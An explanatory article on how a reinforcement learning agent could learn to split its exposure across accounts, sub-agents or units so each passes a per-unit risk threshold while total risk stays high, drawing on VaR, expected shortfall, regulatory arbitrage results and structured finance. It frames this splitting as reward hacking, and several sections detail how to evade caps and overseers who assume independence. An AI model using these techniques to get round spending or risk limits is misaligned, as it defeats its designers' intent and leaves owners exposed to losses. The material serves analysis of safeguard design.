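# When a learning agent would discover that splitting its exposure defeats a per-unit risk threshold

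## What does it mean to split exposure against a per-unit threshold?

A per-unit risk threshold limits the risk of each account, trade, task or sub-agent separately, without limiting their total. An agent can stay under the threshold on every unit and still take a total risk far above it by spreading the risk over enough units.

An agent has $50,000 to place in accounts that earn 2% a year, and no account may hold more than $10,000. It earns $200 a year if it fills one account and $1,000 if it fills five. Each of the five accounts is within the limit, but the agent has the same $50,000 at stake as it would in the single large account that the rule forbids.

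Exposure is the amount that an agent's actions could lose or damage, here $50,000. A unit is whatever the rule checks on its own. Here it is an account, but it could equally be a single action, one run of a task, or a sub-agent that does part of the work. The $10,000 ceiling is the per-unit threshold. Aggregate exposure is the sum over all units, and nothing in this rule limits it. Fragmentation means spreading an exposure over several units so that each passes the threshold while the total does not shrink. In symbols, if *L* is the whole exposure, ρ the way the rule measures it and *c* the threshold, the agent looks for parts such that

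$$L = L_1 + \dots + L_n, \qquad \rho(L_i) \le c \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{although } \rho(L) > c.$$

Financial mathematicians have studied nearly the same kind of splitting. *Risk sharing for capital requirements with multidimensional security markets* (2018) considers a company that divides a portfolio among separate legal entities, such as subsidiaries. *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures* (2020) uses the term "regulatory arbitrage" for splitting a position to reduce the capital that a regulator requires against it. The difference is that splitting lets the company hold less capital against a position it could have held anyway, whereas it lets the agent hold a position that the rule would have blocked.

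Limits of this form already appear in designs for AI agents that spend money. In a worked example from *Provable Compliance* (2026), a company's purchasing agent may pay up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month. Without the monthly limit, the agent could make a $20,000 purchase in four payments or a $200,000 purchase in forty. With it, the agent can still split purchases, but a sixth full-sized payment in the same month fails. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between AI agents, notes that spending policies that only limit single transactions do not track cumulative spending, so a series of valid payments can exceed what the user intended, and colluding agents can spread the payments over several identities. *SoK* bases this on how the policies work, not on observed cases.

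Whether the five accounts are a problem depends on the purpose of the ceiling. If the designer wanted to limit the loss if any one account failed, five full accounts are fine. If the designer wanted the agent to risk no more than $10,000 in total, the agent has followed the rule but defeated its purpose. That would be reward hacking, which means getting a high measured reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

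### Measuring an uncertain loss

So far the exposure has been a known amount of money. Many rules instead limit a measured risk, because nobody knows in advance how much an agent will lose. The exposure *L* is then a random loss, and the rule must specify how to turn it into one number.

Two such measures matter most. Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss level that the actual loss exceeds with no more than a stated probability. Expected shortfall (ES), which some authors call conditional value-at-risk or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst stated fraction of outcomes. At a confidence level α, say 95%, *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) defines them in a form equivalent to this:

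$$\operatorname{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \inf\{\ell : P(L \le \ell) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \operatorname{ES}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \operatorname{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain in *Expected Shortfall* that, among the worst 5% of cases, VaR is the smallest loss and ES is the average loss.

Suppose the bank that holds an account has a 3% chance of failing during the year, and that a failure wipes out the deposit. For a $10,000 account, the loss is zero in 97% of cases, so VaR at the 95% level is zero. Within the worst 5% of cases, the agent loses $10,000 in three-fifths and nothing in the rest, so ES is $6,000. With $50,000 in the account, VaR is still zero and ES is $30,000. VaR remains the benchmark in insurance solvency regulation, according to *VaR at Its Extremes* (2025). The international standard for the capital that banks hold against market losses, the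 Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, has shifted to ES.

A risk measure is subadditive if it never rates a combined position as riskier than the sum of its parts. Acerbi and Tasche explain that when each branch of a bank holds capital against its own risk, a regulator wants to conclude that the bank as a whole holds enough. ES permits that conclusion because it is subadditive, but VaR is not, so a VaR rule can give a large firm an incentive to split in two, as *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* notes. However, subadditivity guarantees only that the total risk is no more than the sum of the parts, and a per-unit threshold doesn't limit that sum. Five accounts with an ES of $6,000 each can have a combined ES of $30,000.

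### What fragmentation is not

Prudent investors also spread money over several accounts. The Basel Committee defines diversification as the reduction in portfolio risk that comes from holding positions that are not perfectly correlated. So the five accounts could be diversification or a way around the threshold, depending on what happens to the others when one fails.

If all five accounts are at the same bank, they fail together, so the agent loses $50,000 with a probability of 3%, exactly as with one large account, and ES for the total stays at $30,000. If they are at five banks that fail independently, each with a probability of 3%, the expected loss is still $1,500. But the probability that two or more banks fail in the same year is now less than 1%, and ES for the total drops to about $11,700, which is a real reduction in risk. A check on single accounts gives the same result in both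 cases, since each account carries the same risk on its own.

The five independent accounts are much safer than $50,000 at one bank, but their ES is still almost twice the single full account's $6,000. An agent can therefore diversify and still exceed the intended limit. The increase in total risk depends on the correlation between units.

Traders split large orders for another reason. Selling a big block of shares at once tends to push the price down, so selling in small pieces lowers a real cost. One can test whether a threshold explains the splitting by imagining the threshold removed. The trader would still split, and so would the investor with five banks. The agent that opened five accounts at one bank only because of the ceiling would put its $50,000 in one account. When motives are mixed, the test shows only how much of the splitting the threshold accounts for.

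### How a reinforcement learning agent comes to do anything

A reinforcement learning agent improves by acting and receiving scores, so nobody has to tell it to open five accounts. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions. A policy is the agent's way of choosing an action given its current state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of rewards. In the running example, the state is the account balances and the remaining cash, the available actions are to open an account, make a deposit or stop, and the reward is the interest. The threshold blocks any deposit that would take an account above $10,000.

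An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to an end, after which the agent starts again. In this example, the agent places one sum of $50,000 in each episode. The return is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, if five deposits in successive steps earn equal rewards totaling $1,000, those rewards are worth about $980 to the agent.

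Training runs on rollouts. A rollout is one sampled attempt, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as executing the policy over a complete episode. After a rollout the training method adjusts the policy so that actions with good results become more likely. In REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods of this kind, the adjustment for an action *a* in state *s* is

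$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy π, *G* is the return that followed the action and η sets the step size. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more probable, and the return determines how hard the update pushes. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) summarises it, actions that lead to high returns gain probability and actions that lead to low returns lose it. Developers now train language models on the same principle. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to such training, describes a model that makes several complete attempts at a prompt, a reward function that scores each one, and an update that favours the moves behind the better scores.

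For example, an agent might produce four rollouts of the $50,000 task, with each attempt scored against the group's average. In three of them it fills one account and stops, for $200 each. In the fourth it opens and fills a second account by chance, for $400. The average is $250, so the fourth attempt is $150 above it and the others are $50 below. The update makes opening a second account more likely and stopping after the first less likely. In later rounds the agent opens two accounts more often and occasionally opens a third. If all four attempts had stopped at one account, each would have scored $200. Verma points out that such a group leaves nothing to reinforce, so the policy doesn't change.

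This is why it matters that the agent explores, meaning that it tries actions other than the ones it currently rates best. The simplest form of exploration is occasional random choice. Murphy gives the example of a player facing a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates, who has to try different machines before settling on the best one.

The designer also has to decide what span of behaviour the risk measure covers. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) divides earlier work on risk-sensitive agents into two groups. One applies the measure once, to the total cost of an episode, and the other applies it period by period. The period-by-period approach differs from a per-unit threshold because each period's figure includes the assessed risk of the periods after it. Under either approach, five deposits within one episode count together.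 But if the agent makes one deposit per episode over five episodes, a measure that stops at the end of the episode covers only $10,000 at a time, which makes the episode the unit.

### Optimal and learnable are different questions

In the running example, splitting exposure across five accounts gives the highest possible reward under the rule, as long as opening an account costs less than the $200 it brings in. Whether training would lead the agent to this policy is a separate question. That depends on what the agent tries during training and how the updates change its policy in response.

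*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a small experiment in which the policy an agent learned differed from the best one. The agent moves on a grid of 25 squares. Reaching a goal eight steps away earns 10 points, each earlier step loses a tenth of a point, and the episode ends at either the goal or a pit four steps away. Falling into the pit normally loses 10 points. Jueng changed it to earn 5, then calculated the best policy exactly. Walking to the goal was still better, with a discounted value of 6.38 against about 4.0 for the pit. In all ten training runs, however, the agent learned to head for the pit, because it was closer and falling in ended the episode before the agent could find out about the goal. When Jueng raised the pit's reward to 20, heading for the pit became the best policy, and all ten runs learned it.

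The agent's behaviour looked the same in both cases, although it had missed the best policy under its reward in the first and found it in the second. The behaviour of an agent that fills one account and stops is ambiguous in the same way. Splitting may not increase its reward, or it may increase it greatly and the agent has never opened a second account. Jueng's grid contains no risk threshold and its agent learns with a simple table of action values, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often training would fail to discover splitting. It does show that calculating the best policy and predicting what training will produce require separate evidence.

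Six conditions may decide the two answers, though some may help without being necessary. Three concern the rule and the agent's environment. First, the rule checks the risk of each unit but never the total. Second, the agent has boundary control, meaning it can decide how many accounts exist and where one ends and the next begins. Third, the accounts have hidden correlation, meaning they tend to fail together in a way that checking any single account would not reveal.

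The other three concern training. First, the agent explores enough to open a second account at least occasionally. Second, reward earned in one account can strengthen a decision made in another. Third, the developers apply enough optimisation pressure, meaning training or search aimed at raising the score, for a rare early success to grow into a settled policy.

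## When does splitting an exposure pay?

Splitting an exposure pays when the penalties on the parts, plus the cost of the extra units, come to less than the penalty on the whole. Let *P* be the penalty that the rule attaches to a loss and *K*(*n*) the cost of running *n* units. An agent gains from splitting *L* into *n* parts if

$$P(L_1) + \dots + P(L_n) + K(n) - K(1) < P(L).$$

The earnings from the exposure drop out, because the agent holds the same exposure either way.

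The penalty can be a charge or a cap. A charge grows with the measured risk of each unit, like the capital that a bank has to hold against a position, so the agent wants the sum of the charges to be small. A cap is the per-unit threshold *c* itself. The rule blocks or fines any unit above *c* and doesn't penalize the rest, so a unit far below *c* is treated no better than one exactly at *c*. Most of the mathematics comes from finance and deals with charges, while the thresholds set for AI agents are more often caps. Some splits get past a cap without reducing the total charge, so the two have to be treated separately.

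### The cost of another unit

In the running example of $50,000 and a $10,000 limit per account, let *m* be the gain per dollar, 2% a year, and *k* the cost of each account after the first. Another full account brings in *mc* and costs *k*, so it pays when

$$mc > k.$$

Here *mc* is $200. Suppose the agent pays a fine of $5,000 if any account exceeds the limit. Its yearly result then depends on *k* as follows.

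| What the agent does | Extra accounts cost $50 | Extra accounts cost $250 |
|---|---|---|
| Fills one account and stops | $200 | $200 |
| Fills two accounts | $350 | $150 |
| Fills five accounts | $800 | $0 |
| Puts all $50,000 in one account and pays the fine | −$4,000 | −$4,000 |

If each extra account costs $50, it adds a net $150, and the agent does best with five accounts. If each costs $250, it loses the agent $50, so the agent does best by filling only one, as the designer wanted.

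The fine affects only whether the agent prefers splitting to openly breaching the limit. At $50 per account, the four extra accounts cost $200, so any fine above $200 makes splitting the better choice. If a designer discovers the five accounts and raises the fine to $50,000, the agent will still split, because an agent that splits never pays the fine.

An account that the agent can't fill is worth opening only if the deposit exceeds the break-even amount, *k*/*m*. At $50 per account that is $2,500, so an agent with $52,000 would leave the last $2,000 idle. Costs may also rise with the number of accounts. If the second account costs $50, the third $100, the fourth $150 and the fifth $200, the agent fills four and is indifferent about the fifth. Delay doesn't change which accounts are worth opening if the agent pays for each account in the same step in which it earns the reward, because discounting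 shrinks the cost and the reward by the same factor.

The formula also depends on what the reward includes. With a 3% chance that the bank fails, each dollar on deposit earns two cents and has an expected loss of three. If the reward subtracted losses, *m* would be about minus one cent and the agent would not open even the first account. Splitting increases the reward in the example because the reward counts interest but not losses, which only the threshold limits. If the reward included losses, splitting would still increase it, but only for exposures whose gain exceeds their expected loss.

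### Splitting by size

The five accounts are a split by size, since each holds a fifth of the money and bears a fifth of the same loss. VaR and ES are both proportional to the size of the position, so a part of size *L*/*n* has a measured risk of ρ(*L*)/*n*. Each part meets the cap *c* once *n* reaches ρ(*L*)/*c*. Splitting the position into enough units therefore meets any cap above zero.

Splitting an exposure doesn't reduce its total charge, because the *n* parts carry charges of ρ(*L*)/*n* each, which add up to ρ(*L*). For example, an investment that loses $100 with a probability of 10% and otherwise loses nothing has a VaR of $100 at the 95% level. If it is split in half, each half has a VaR of $50 and passes a cap of $70, but the two charges still sum to $100.

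This holds even when the parts aren't proportional. *Counter-monotonic risk allocations and distortion risk measures* (Ghossoub, Ren and Wang, 2024) covers a family of measures that includes VaR and ES. For all of them, the charges on parts that rise and fall together sum to the charge on the whole. For instance, an agent would save nothing by having one unit bear the first $40 of any loss and another bear the rest. To lower a VaR charge, the agent needs parts that do not lose together.

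### Splitting by loss event

Galichon constructs such parts in *The VaR at Risk* (2021, first drafted in 2008). A manager runs a trading floor with a total loss *L* between zero and a maximum *M*. The manager decides how many desks there are and which losses each desk bears. Every desk must hold capital equal to the VaR of its own loss, and the manager wants to minimize the total capital. Galichon shows in four steps how the manager can reduce this total to zero.

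1. Cut the range from zero to *M* into bands, each so narrow that the total loss falls into it with a probability below 1 − α. At the 95% level, that means below 5%.
2. Assign one band to each desk. If the total loss falls into a desk's band, that desk bears all of it, and otherwise it bears nothing:

$$L_i = L \cdot \mathbf{1}\{x_{i-1} < L < x_i\},$$

where the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

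3. The total loss always falls into exactly one band, so the desks' losses add up to *L*. Nothing has disappeared.
4. Each desk loses anything at all with a probability below 5%. Its VaR at the 95% level is therefore zero, and so is the sum.

Suppose the total loss is equally likely to take any value between zero and $100,000, so its VaR is $95,000. With 21 desks and 21 equal bands, each desk has a 4.8% chance of a loss, so its VaR is zero. When the loss falls in the top band, the desk with that band loses about $97,600 on average, but it holds no capital against this loss. VaR depends on how often a desk loses more than a given amount, not on how much more, so the manager can give a desk a loss of any size if the loss is rare enough.

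The construction requires a loss that varies continuously. An investment that loses either exactly $100 or nothing can't be cut into narrow bands, because the whole 10% probability falls on a single amount. In Galichon's solution for this case, the parent company sets up *N* subsidiaries. When a loss occurs, it picks one at random, each with probability 1/*N*, to cover the entire loss. If *N* is large enough, each subsidiary is so unlikely to be picked that its VaR is zero.

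The number of subsidiaries, *N*, is large enough if *N* > 1/(1 − α), where α is the confidence level. Wang (2016) gives this condition in *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement*, a set of lecture slides. By this condition, 21 subsidiaries are enough at the 95% level and 101 at the 99% level. Fewer will do if losses are uncommon. For the investment that loses $100 with a probability of 10%, three subsidiaries are enough at the 95% level, since each bears the loss with a probability of only 3.3%. Galichon's text has *N* ≥ 1/α, but with α as the confidence level this must be a slip, because at 95% it would permit two subsidiaries, and each could then face a loss half the time.

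These numbers depend on the confidence level and on how often a loss occurs, but not on its size. Three subsidiaries would keep a loss of $100 million out of VaR just as well as a loss of $100, whereas a split by size needs a million times as many units for the larger loss.

However, a split by loss event is harder to arrange than opening five accounts, which requires no coordination between them. In Galichon's construction, someone has to write contracts that specify which desk pays in which circumstances, though Galichon notes that combinations of ordinary options can approximate them. An AI agent would need an equivalent, such as a rule that books each failed order to one randomly chosen sub-agent. Galichon also calls the example far too stylised to model what happened in the credit markets in 2007 and 2008. The example proves that the split exists for a manager who knows the loss distribution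 and controls the firm's structure, but it involves no learning.

The manager in this construction pays nothing for extra desks. Galichon suggests adding a cost that rises with the number of desks, like *K*(*n*) above, but does not specify how high a regulator should set it.

### How far the charge can fall

For any risk measure ρ and loss *L*, Wang defines regulatory arbitrage as the saving ρ(*L*) − Ψ(*L*), where Ψ(*L*) is the lowest total charge that a firm can reach by dividing *L* in any way into any number of parts. The saving is zero for every loss exactly when ρ is subadditive. For other measures, it may be finite for every loss, infinite for some losses, or infinite for all of them.

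VaR is in the last group. Galichon's total stops at zero only because the manager may not give a desk a negative VaR. Without that restriction, the units can add bets against one another. Suppose there are 21 units, each assigned a separate event with probability 1/21. Outside its own event, a unit collects $10,000. In its own event, it bears the whole loss and pays $10,000 to each of the other 20. The payments cancel out, so the total loss is unchanged. But each unit makes $10,000 in more than 95% of cases, so its VaR is −$10,000 and the sum of the VaRs is −$210,000. Raising the bets lowers the sum without limit. An agent under a cap has less use for these bets, because a unit with a VaR of zero already passes.

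Measures with finite savings are worth a look too, because with some of them a plain split by size lowers the charge. Wang shows that the saving is always finite for convex measures that depend only on the loss distribution. (Convex here means that a mixture of two positions never rates as riskier than the same mixture of their ratings.) One of these is the entropic risk measure, which gives large losses exponentially more weight:

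$$\rho(L) = \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\gamma L}\right].$$

With γ = 0.05, a 10% chance of losing $100 has a charge of $55.10. Splitting the exposure into halves reduces the total charge to $30.00, and splitting it into fifths reduces it to $15.90. As the number of parts grows, the total approaches the expected loss of $10 but never falls below it. The same happens with any penalty that grows faster than the position, such as one on the square of the loss. A designer might choose such a penalty to be especially strict about large exposures, which would give the agent a reason to split them.

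### A fixed number of units

An agent may not be able to create 21 units. Galichon left open what the lowest total VaR charge is when the number of units has an upper limit. Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, found the answer. With *n* units, all measured at confidence level α,

$$\min \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{VaR}_\alpha(L_i) = \operatorname{VaR}_{1-n(1-\alpha)}(L),$$

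as long as *n*(1 − α) is below 1. In other words, each unit gives the agent another 5% of cases to ignore. Two units at the 95% level bring the charge down to the VaR of the whole at 90%, and four bring it down to the VaR at 80%.

The split that achieves this resembles Galichon's. One unit bears the whole loss in the worst 5% of cases, another bears it in the next-worst 5%, and so on. The last unit bears the loss in all remaining cases, and every other unit has a VaR of zero.

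Suppose the loss is always at least $10,000 and exceeds any larger amount *x* with probability (10,000/*x*)², so that doubling the amount cuts the probability to a quarter. The lowest total charges are then:

| Units | Lowest total VaR charge at 95% | Saved by the last unit added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $44,721 | |
| 2 | $31,623 | $13,098 |
| 3 | $25,820 | $5,803 |
| 4 | $22,361 | $3,459 |
| 5 | $20,000 | $2,361 |

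If every dollar of charge costs the agent a dollar and each extra unit costs $5,000, the agent stops at three units. With four units, the one that bears the worst 5% of cases has an average loss of about $89,400 when it loses, and its charge is zero. So an agent can benefit from splitting into only a few units, and in this example the first extra unit saves the most.

Embrechts and colleagues prove that if even one unit is measured by VaR, a small error in the assumed loss distribution can make the best split much worse than it looked. In the example, the top unit's slice has a probability of exactly 5%. If the true figure is 5.1%, its VaR jumps from zero to about $44,700. An agent that has to estimate its own risks can avoid this problem by accepting a slightly higher total charge. If the first three of the four units take slices of 4.5% instead of 5%, the charge rises from $22,361 to about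 $23,250, and a small error no longer matters.

The split doesn't require a central planner either. Embrechts and colleagues also consider separate firms that trade risks, each trying to lower its own charge. Under a condition on how often losses occur, the same division of the loss is a market equilibrium. When the loss is rare enough for the firms to hide all of it, the price of passing on risk is zero, because no firm needs to pay for protection against a loss that doesn't count toward its charge. They conclude that a regulator who relies on VaR has to restrict fragmentation within firms. They add that Weber extended the formula from VaR to a wider class of risk measures.

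Checking each unit under several models of the world and using the worst result would not catch these splits, because the agent can use more parts. Banking rules already require stress tests of this kind, but *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (Liu, Mao and Wang, 2024) finds that the worst of several VaRs misses tail risk much as a single VaR does. If a loss has a probability of 10% under one model and 30% under another, each of seven randomly assigned parts has a loss probability of at most 4.3% and a VaR of zero under both models.

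In all these splits, only one unit loses at a time. Wang and Wei (2020), in *Characterizing optimal allocations in quantile-based risk sharing*, confirm that such mutually exclusive parts are important in the best splits under quantile measures like VaR. In a split by size, however, all the parts lose together.

### Does expected shortfall solve the problem?

The usual reply is to replace VaR with a subadditive measure such as ES. This works for charges, because no split then lowers the total charge and each extra unit only adds its own cost. The result of Embrechts and colleagues also covers this case. If all units are measured by ES at the same level, the lowest total charge is the ES of the whole, however many units there are.

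The levels do have to be the same across units. A loss of $100 with a probability of 5% has an ES of $100 at the 95% level and $50 at the 90% level. An agent with one unit at each level would halve its charge by moving the entire loss to the unit at the 90% level.

Rau-Bredow (2019) objects to subadditivity itself because merging two banks can create extra risk. For instance, a merger can lead to higher deposit insurance payouts, and to more contagion if banks have lent to one another. A subadditive measure can't reflect this extra risk. If Rau-Bredow is right, splitting sometimes reduces overall risk, and a rule that rewards it is not always wrong. But the argument is about separate banks with their own owners and creditors, while the agent's five accounts belong to one owner, who bears the sum of their losses.

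Splitting can, however, bring an exposure under a per-unit cap. Suppose the exposure is again a 10% chance of losing $100, and the cap on ES at the 95% level is $70 per unit. The loss is $100 throughout the worst 5% of cases, so the ES of the whole exposure is $100 and it fails. If the exposure is divided into three parts by random assignment, each part has a 3.3% chance of losing $100. That covers two-thirds of the worst 5% of cases, so each part has an ES of about $66.70 and passes.

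| | VaR of each unit | Sum of VaR | ES of each unit | Sum of ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Two halves, split by size | $50 | $100 | $50 | $100 |
| Three parts, split by loss event | $0 | $0 | $66.70 | $200 |

ES removes the gain from splitting when the rule adds up the units' charges, but not when each unit only has to stay within a cap. Under an ES charge, the three-way split raises the agent's bill from $100 to $200. Under an ES cap, nobody adds up the three figures, so the agent gets its $100 exposure approved, and the owner still has a 10% chance of losing $100.

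The two halves also pass, and they use one unit fewer. Splitting by size is therefore the better choice against an ES cap, and the agent needs no contracts between its units.

A subadditive measure does still give the designer something that VaR does not, namely a limit on the total that depends on the number of units. Suppose that ρ is subadditive and that *n* units have all passed, so that ρ(*L*ᵢ) ≤ *c* for each. Joining the units one at a time, and applying subadditivity at each step, gives

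$$\rho(L_1 + \dots + L_n) \le \rho(L_1) + \dots + \rho(L_n) \le nc.$$

No limit on total ES smaller than *nc* holds in general, because the total reaches *nc* when every unit is exactly at the cap and the units always lose together. If the designer knows there will never be more than ten units, a cap of $1,000 on each keeps the total ES within $10,000, but an agent that keeps its exposure in one unit is then limited to $1,000. If the agent can keep adding units, *nc* grows with each one, so the guarantee constrains the total very little.

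VaR has no such limit, even with only two units. Suppose each unit loses an amount *A* with a probability of 4%, and they never lose it at the same time. Each then has a VaR of zero at the 95% level and passes any cap. Together they lose *A* with a probability of 8%, so the VaR of the total is *A*. This holds for any *A*, whether $100 or $100 million.

VaR caps give a weaker guarantee, which limits how often the total exceeds *nc* but not the size of the loss. The total can exceed *nc* only if at least one unit exceeds *c*, and each unit does so with a probability of at most 5%. With five units, the probability can therefore be up to 25%, and with 20 units the bound reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

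Even the ES guarantee limits measured risk rather than losses. Suppose a bet loses $30 with a probability of 1% and otherwise wins $10. In the worst 5% of cases, it loses $30 a fifth of the time and wins $10 the rest of the time, for an average profit of $2, so its ES is −$2. A bet a thousand times as large has an ES of −$2,000 and a 1% chance of losing $30,000, and it passes any cap of zero or more. Herdegen and Khan (2020), in *A Dual Characterisation of Regulatory Arbitrage for Coherent Risk Measures*, study when a financial market offers such opportunities, which they also call regulatory arbitrage. They prove that only a measure as conservative as the worst case can rule them out in every market. An agent that finds such a bet has no reason to split it, because the whole bet already passes.

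## What does hidden correlation between units add?

Hidden correlation makes the total loss from splitting larger and more sudden. An agent can often profit from splitting without it, but hidden correlation becomes essential when an overseer adds up the units' risks as if they were independent.

### The same reading on every unit

If 100 units each lose $1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise lose nothing, every unit has a VaR of zero and an ES of 20 cents at the 95% level. The expected total loss is $1, but the rest of the total loss distribution depends on how the failures are related. The units may fail independently, or they may all fail in one common shock, such as the collapse of a bank that holds all of them. The failures may also be mutually exclusive, so that exactly one unit fails every time.

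| | Independent | One common shock | Mutually exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total loss | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Standard deviation of the total | about $1 | about $10 | $0 |
| Chance of losing $5 or more | 0.3% | 1% | 0% |
| VaR of the total at 95% | $3 | $0 | $1 |
| ES of the total at 95% | $3.45 | $20 | $1 |

Under the common shock, a loss of $5 or more is only about three times as likely as under independence, but the loss is always $100. This case has the lowest VaR of the three because the loss occurs less than 5% of the time. Even an overseer who applied VaR to the total would miss the risk of a $100 loss.

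Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019) prove in *Model Risk in Credit Risk* that if *n* interchangeable units each fail with probability *p*, the number of failures can follow any distribution between 0 and *n* whose average is *np*. Given only the single readings for the 100 units, the VaR of the total can therefore be anywhere from $0 to $19 and its ES anywhere from $1 to $20.

Even a weak correlation matters when there are many units. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

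$$\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}.$$

With 100 units, a correlation of 0.05 makes the standard deviation of the total loss about 2.4 times as large as under independence. Estimating correlations that precisely is hard. Liu, Liu and Teng (2025) note in *Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem* that risk managers often collect data on each product separately. Even with joint data, correlation estimates tend to be inaccurate.

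Joint records can still reveal the correlation. Suppose each unit has a 1% chance of failing every year. The chance of 20 years without any loss is 82% under the common shock, but about two in a billion if the units are independent. However, the overseer has to be sure of the 1%. Otherwise, 20 years without a loss look like evidence that the units are safer than anyone thought.

### Is correlation a necessary condition?

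Hidden correlation doesn't add to the agent's incentive to split under a pure per-unit rule. The interest on another account and the cost of opening it don't depend on whether the accounts fail together, so five accounts at one bank earn as much as five at independent banks that pay the same rate. The agent takes more risk than the designer intended in both cases, and correlation affects only how much more. Splitting by loss event even requires that the parts never lose together, which is the opposite of a common shock.

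The answer changes if the overseer limits total ES but calculates it as if the units were independent. Suppose an exposure has a 1% probability of losing $100, and the overseer allows a total ES of $5. The agent divides the exposure into equal parts that all lose in the same event.

| Number of parts | ES the overseer calculates | Actual ES |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $20 |
| 5 | $20 | $20 |
| 10 | $10.88 | $20 |
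| 20 | $6.79 | $20 |
| 100 | $3.45 | $20 |

With 100 parts, the exposure passes. The first four extra parts don't help the agent, because the calculated chance that any part fails is still below 5%. The agent does need hidden correlation here, because if the parts were really independent, the overseer's figure would be correct and the total would be within the limit.

Some multi-agent designs rely on this assumption. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes having several agents do each step and using their consensus, with a target of 3.4 failures per million. If each agent errs with probability *p* and the agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the paper's bound on the failure rate includes a term ρ*p*. With *p* at 5% and ρ at only 0.01, that term alone is 500 per million. Yet the paper puts the highest tolerable correlation at about 0.99. Its bound implies a limit below 0.0001, and its formula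 gives one minus that limit, apparently because of an algebra slip.

An overseer can also use a calculation that holds under any correlation. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) divides an allowed probability of a bad outcome among the agents in a workflow. The chance that at least one agent exceeds a given loss is never more than the sum of the individual chances. The paper assumes independence only to prove that its method finds a nearly optimal workflow. However, the method limits the largest loss of any single agent, not the total loss. And like the guarantee from VaR caps, the bound rules out nothing once there are enough units for the individual chances to sum to 1.

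### When an agent would look for correlated units

If correlated and independent units pay the same, an agent under a per-unit rule has no reason to prefer either. It will look for correlated units if they pay more and the rule doesn't account for correlation. For example, suppose five banks that depend on the same property market pay 2.5% a year, five unrelated banks pay 2%, and each bank has a 3% chance of failing. On $50,000, the agent earns $1,250 a year from the first group or $1,000 from the second, and every account passes the same check.

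Banks face a similar choice when they lend. In *Ratings-Based Regulation and Systematic Risk Incentives*, Iannotta, Pennacchi and Santos (2018) show that among loans with the same credit rating, those to borrowers who are especially likely to default in a recession pay more interest. A capital rule based on ratings treats all loans with the same rating alike. Among 165 US banks, those with less capital tended to choose loans with more of this shared risk and higher interest. Iannotta and colleagues conclude that setting capital charges asset by asset, without regard to correlations, can encourage excessive portfolio risk. Like the agent, the banks face a rule that ignores correlation, but the evidence is observational, and bankers already know which loans pay more.

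Part of the incentive in their model comes from deposit insurance, which leaves the government to cover losses that the bank can't. An agent has the same incentive if its penalty for losses is capped. Suppose the reward in the running example subtracts at most $10,000 of losses a year, and opening accounts is free.

| What the agent holds | Interest | Expected penalty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
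| One full account | $200 | $300 | −$100 |
| Five accounts at independent banks | $1,000 | $1,413 | −$413 |
| Five accounts at one bank | $1,000 | $300 | $700 |

If the five accounts are at independent banks, there is a 14% chance that at least one bank fails, and the first failure costs the agent the full $10,000. If all five are at a single bank, the chance is 3%, and losing all five costs the agent no more than losing one. So in this case the agent has an incentive to split only if the accounts fail together, even though nobody adds up the exposures.

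### Structured finance

Before 2008, banks and investors bought large amounts of securities whose safety depended on a correlation that nobody knew well. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the mechanism with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. An issuer pools the bonds and sells a junior and a senior claim on the pool. The junior claim bears the first loss, so the senior claim defaults only if both bonds do. The chance of that is 1% if defaults are uncorrelated and 10% if they are perfectly correlated, even though each bond is equally risky in both cases.

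Rating agencies had built their expertise on the bonds of single companies, which they assessed one at a time without considering how defaults were related. To rate claims on a pool of bonds, they had to estimate how defaults were related. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, in which each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and any two bonds in the same pool had a default correlation of 0.2. The senior claim, which made up 88% of each pool, earned the top rating of AAA. Coval and colleagues then combined the middle-ranking claims from all 40 pools and divided them into new senior, middle and junior claims. If the true correlation within the pools was higher than 0.2, the ratings fell as follows (leaving out plus and minus signs).

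| Default correlation | Senior claim on the bonds | Middle claim on the combined claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | AAA | AAA |
| 0.4 | A | B |
| 0.6 | BBB | C |

The average loss on the bonds is the same in every row. A mistake about correlation alone was enough to move a security from the best rating to near the bottom of the scale.

In this market, the nearest equivalent of a per-unit threshold was the capital rule for banks. It set capital according to each security's own rating, and a AAA security required only half as much as other investment-grade securities. But a rating doesn't show whether a security is likely to default at the same time as others. Pooling many loans averages out the bad luck of single borrowers, so the senior claims mostly carry the risk of a general downturn. A bank could therefore hold many AAA claims that each looked safe but were all vulnerable to the same recession.

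About 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 14% of the initially AAA-rated claims on pools of asset-backed securities. Correlation was one cause, but Coval and colleagues also describe falling lending standards and a rating model that assumed house prices would keep rising.

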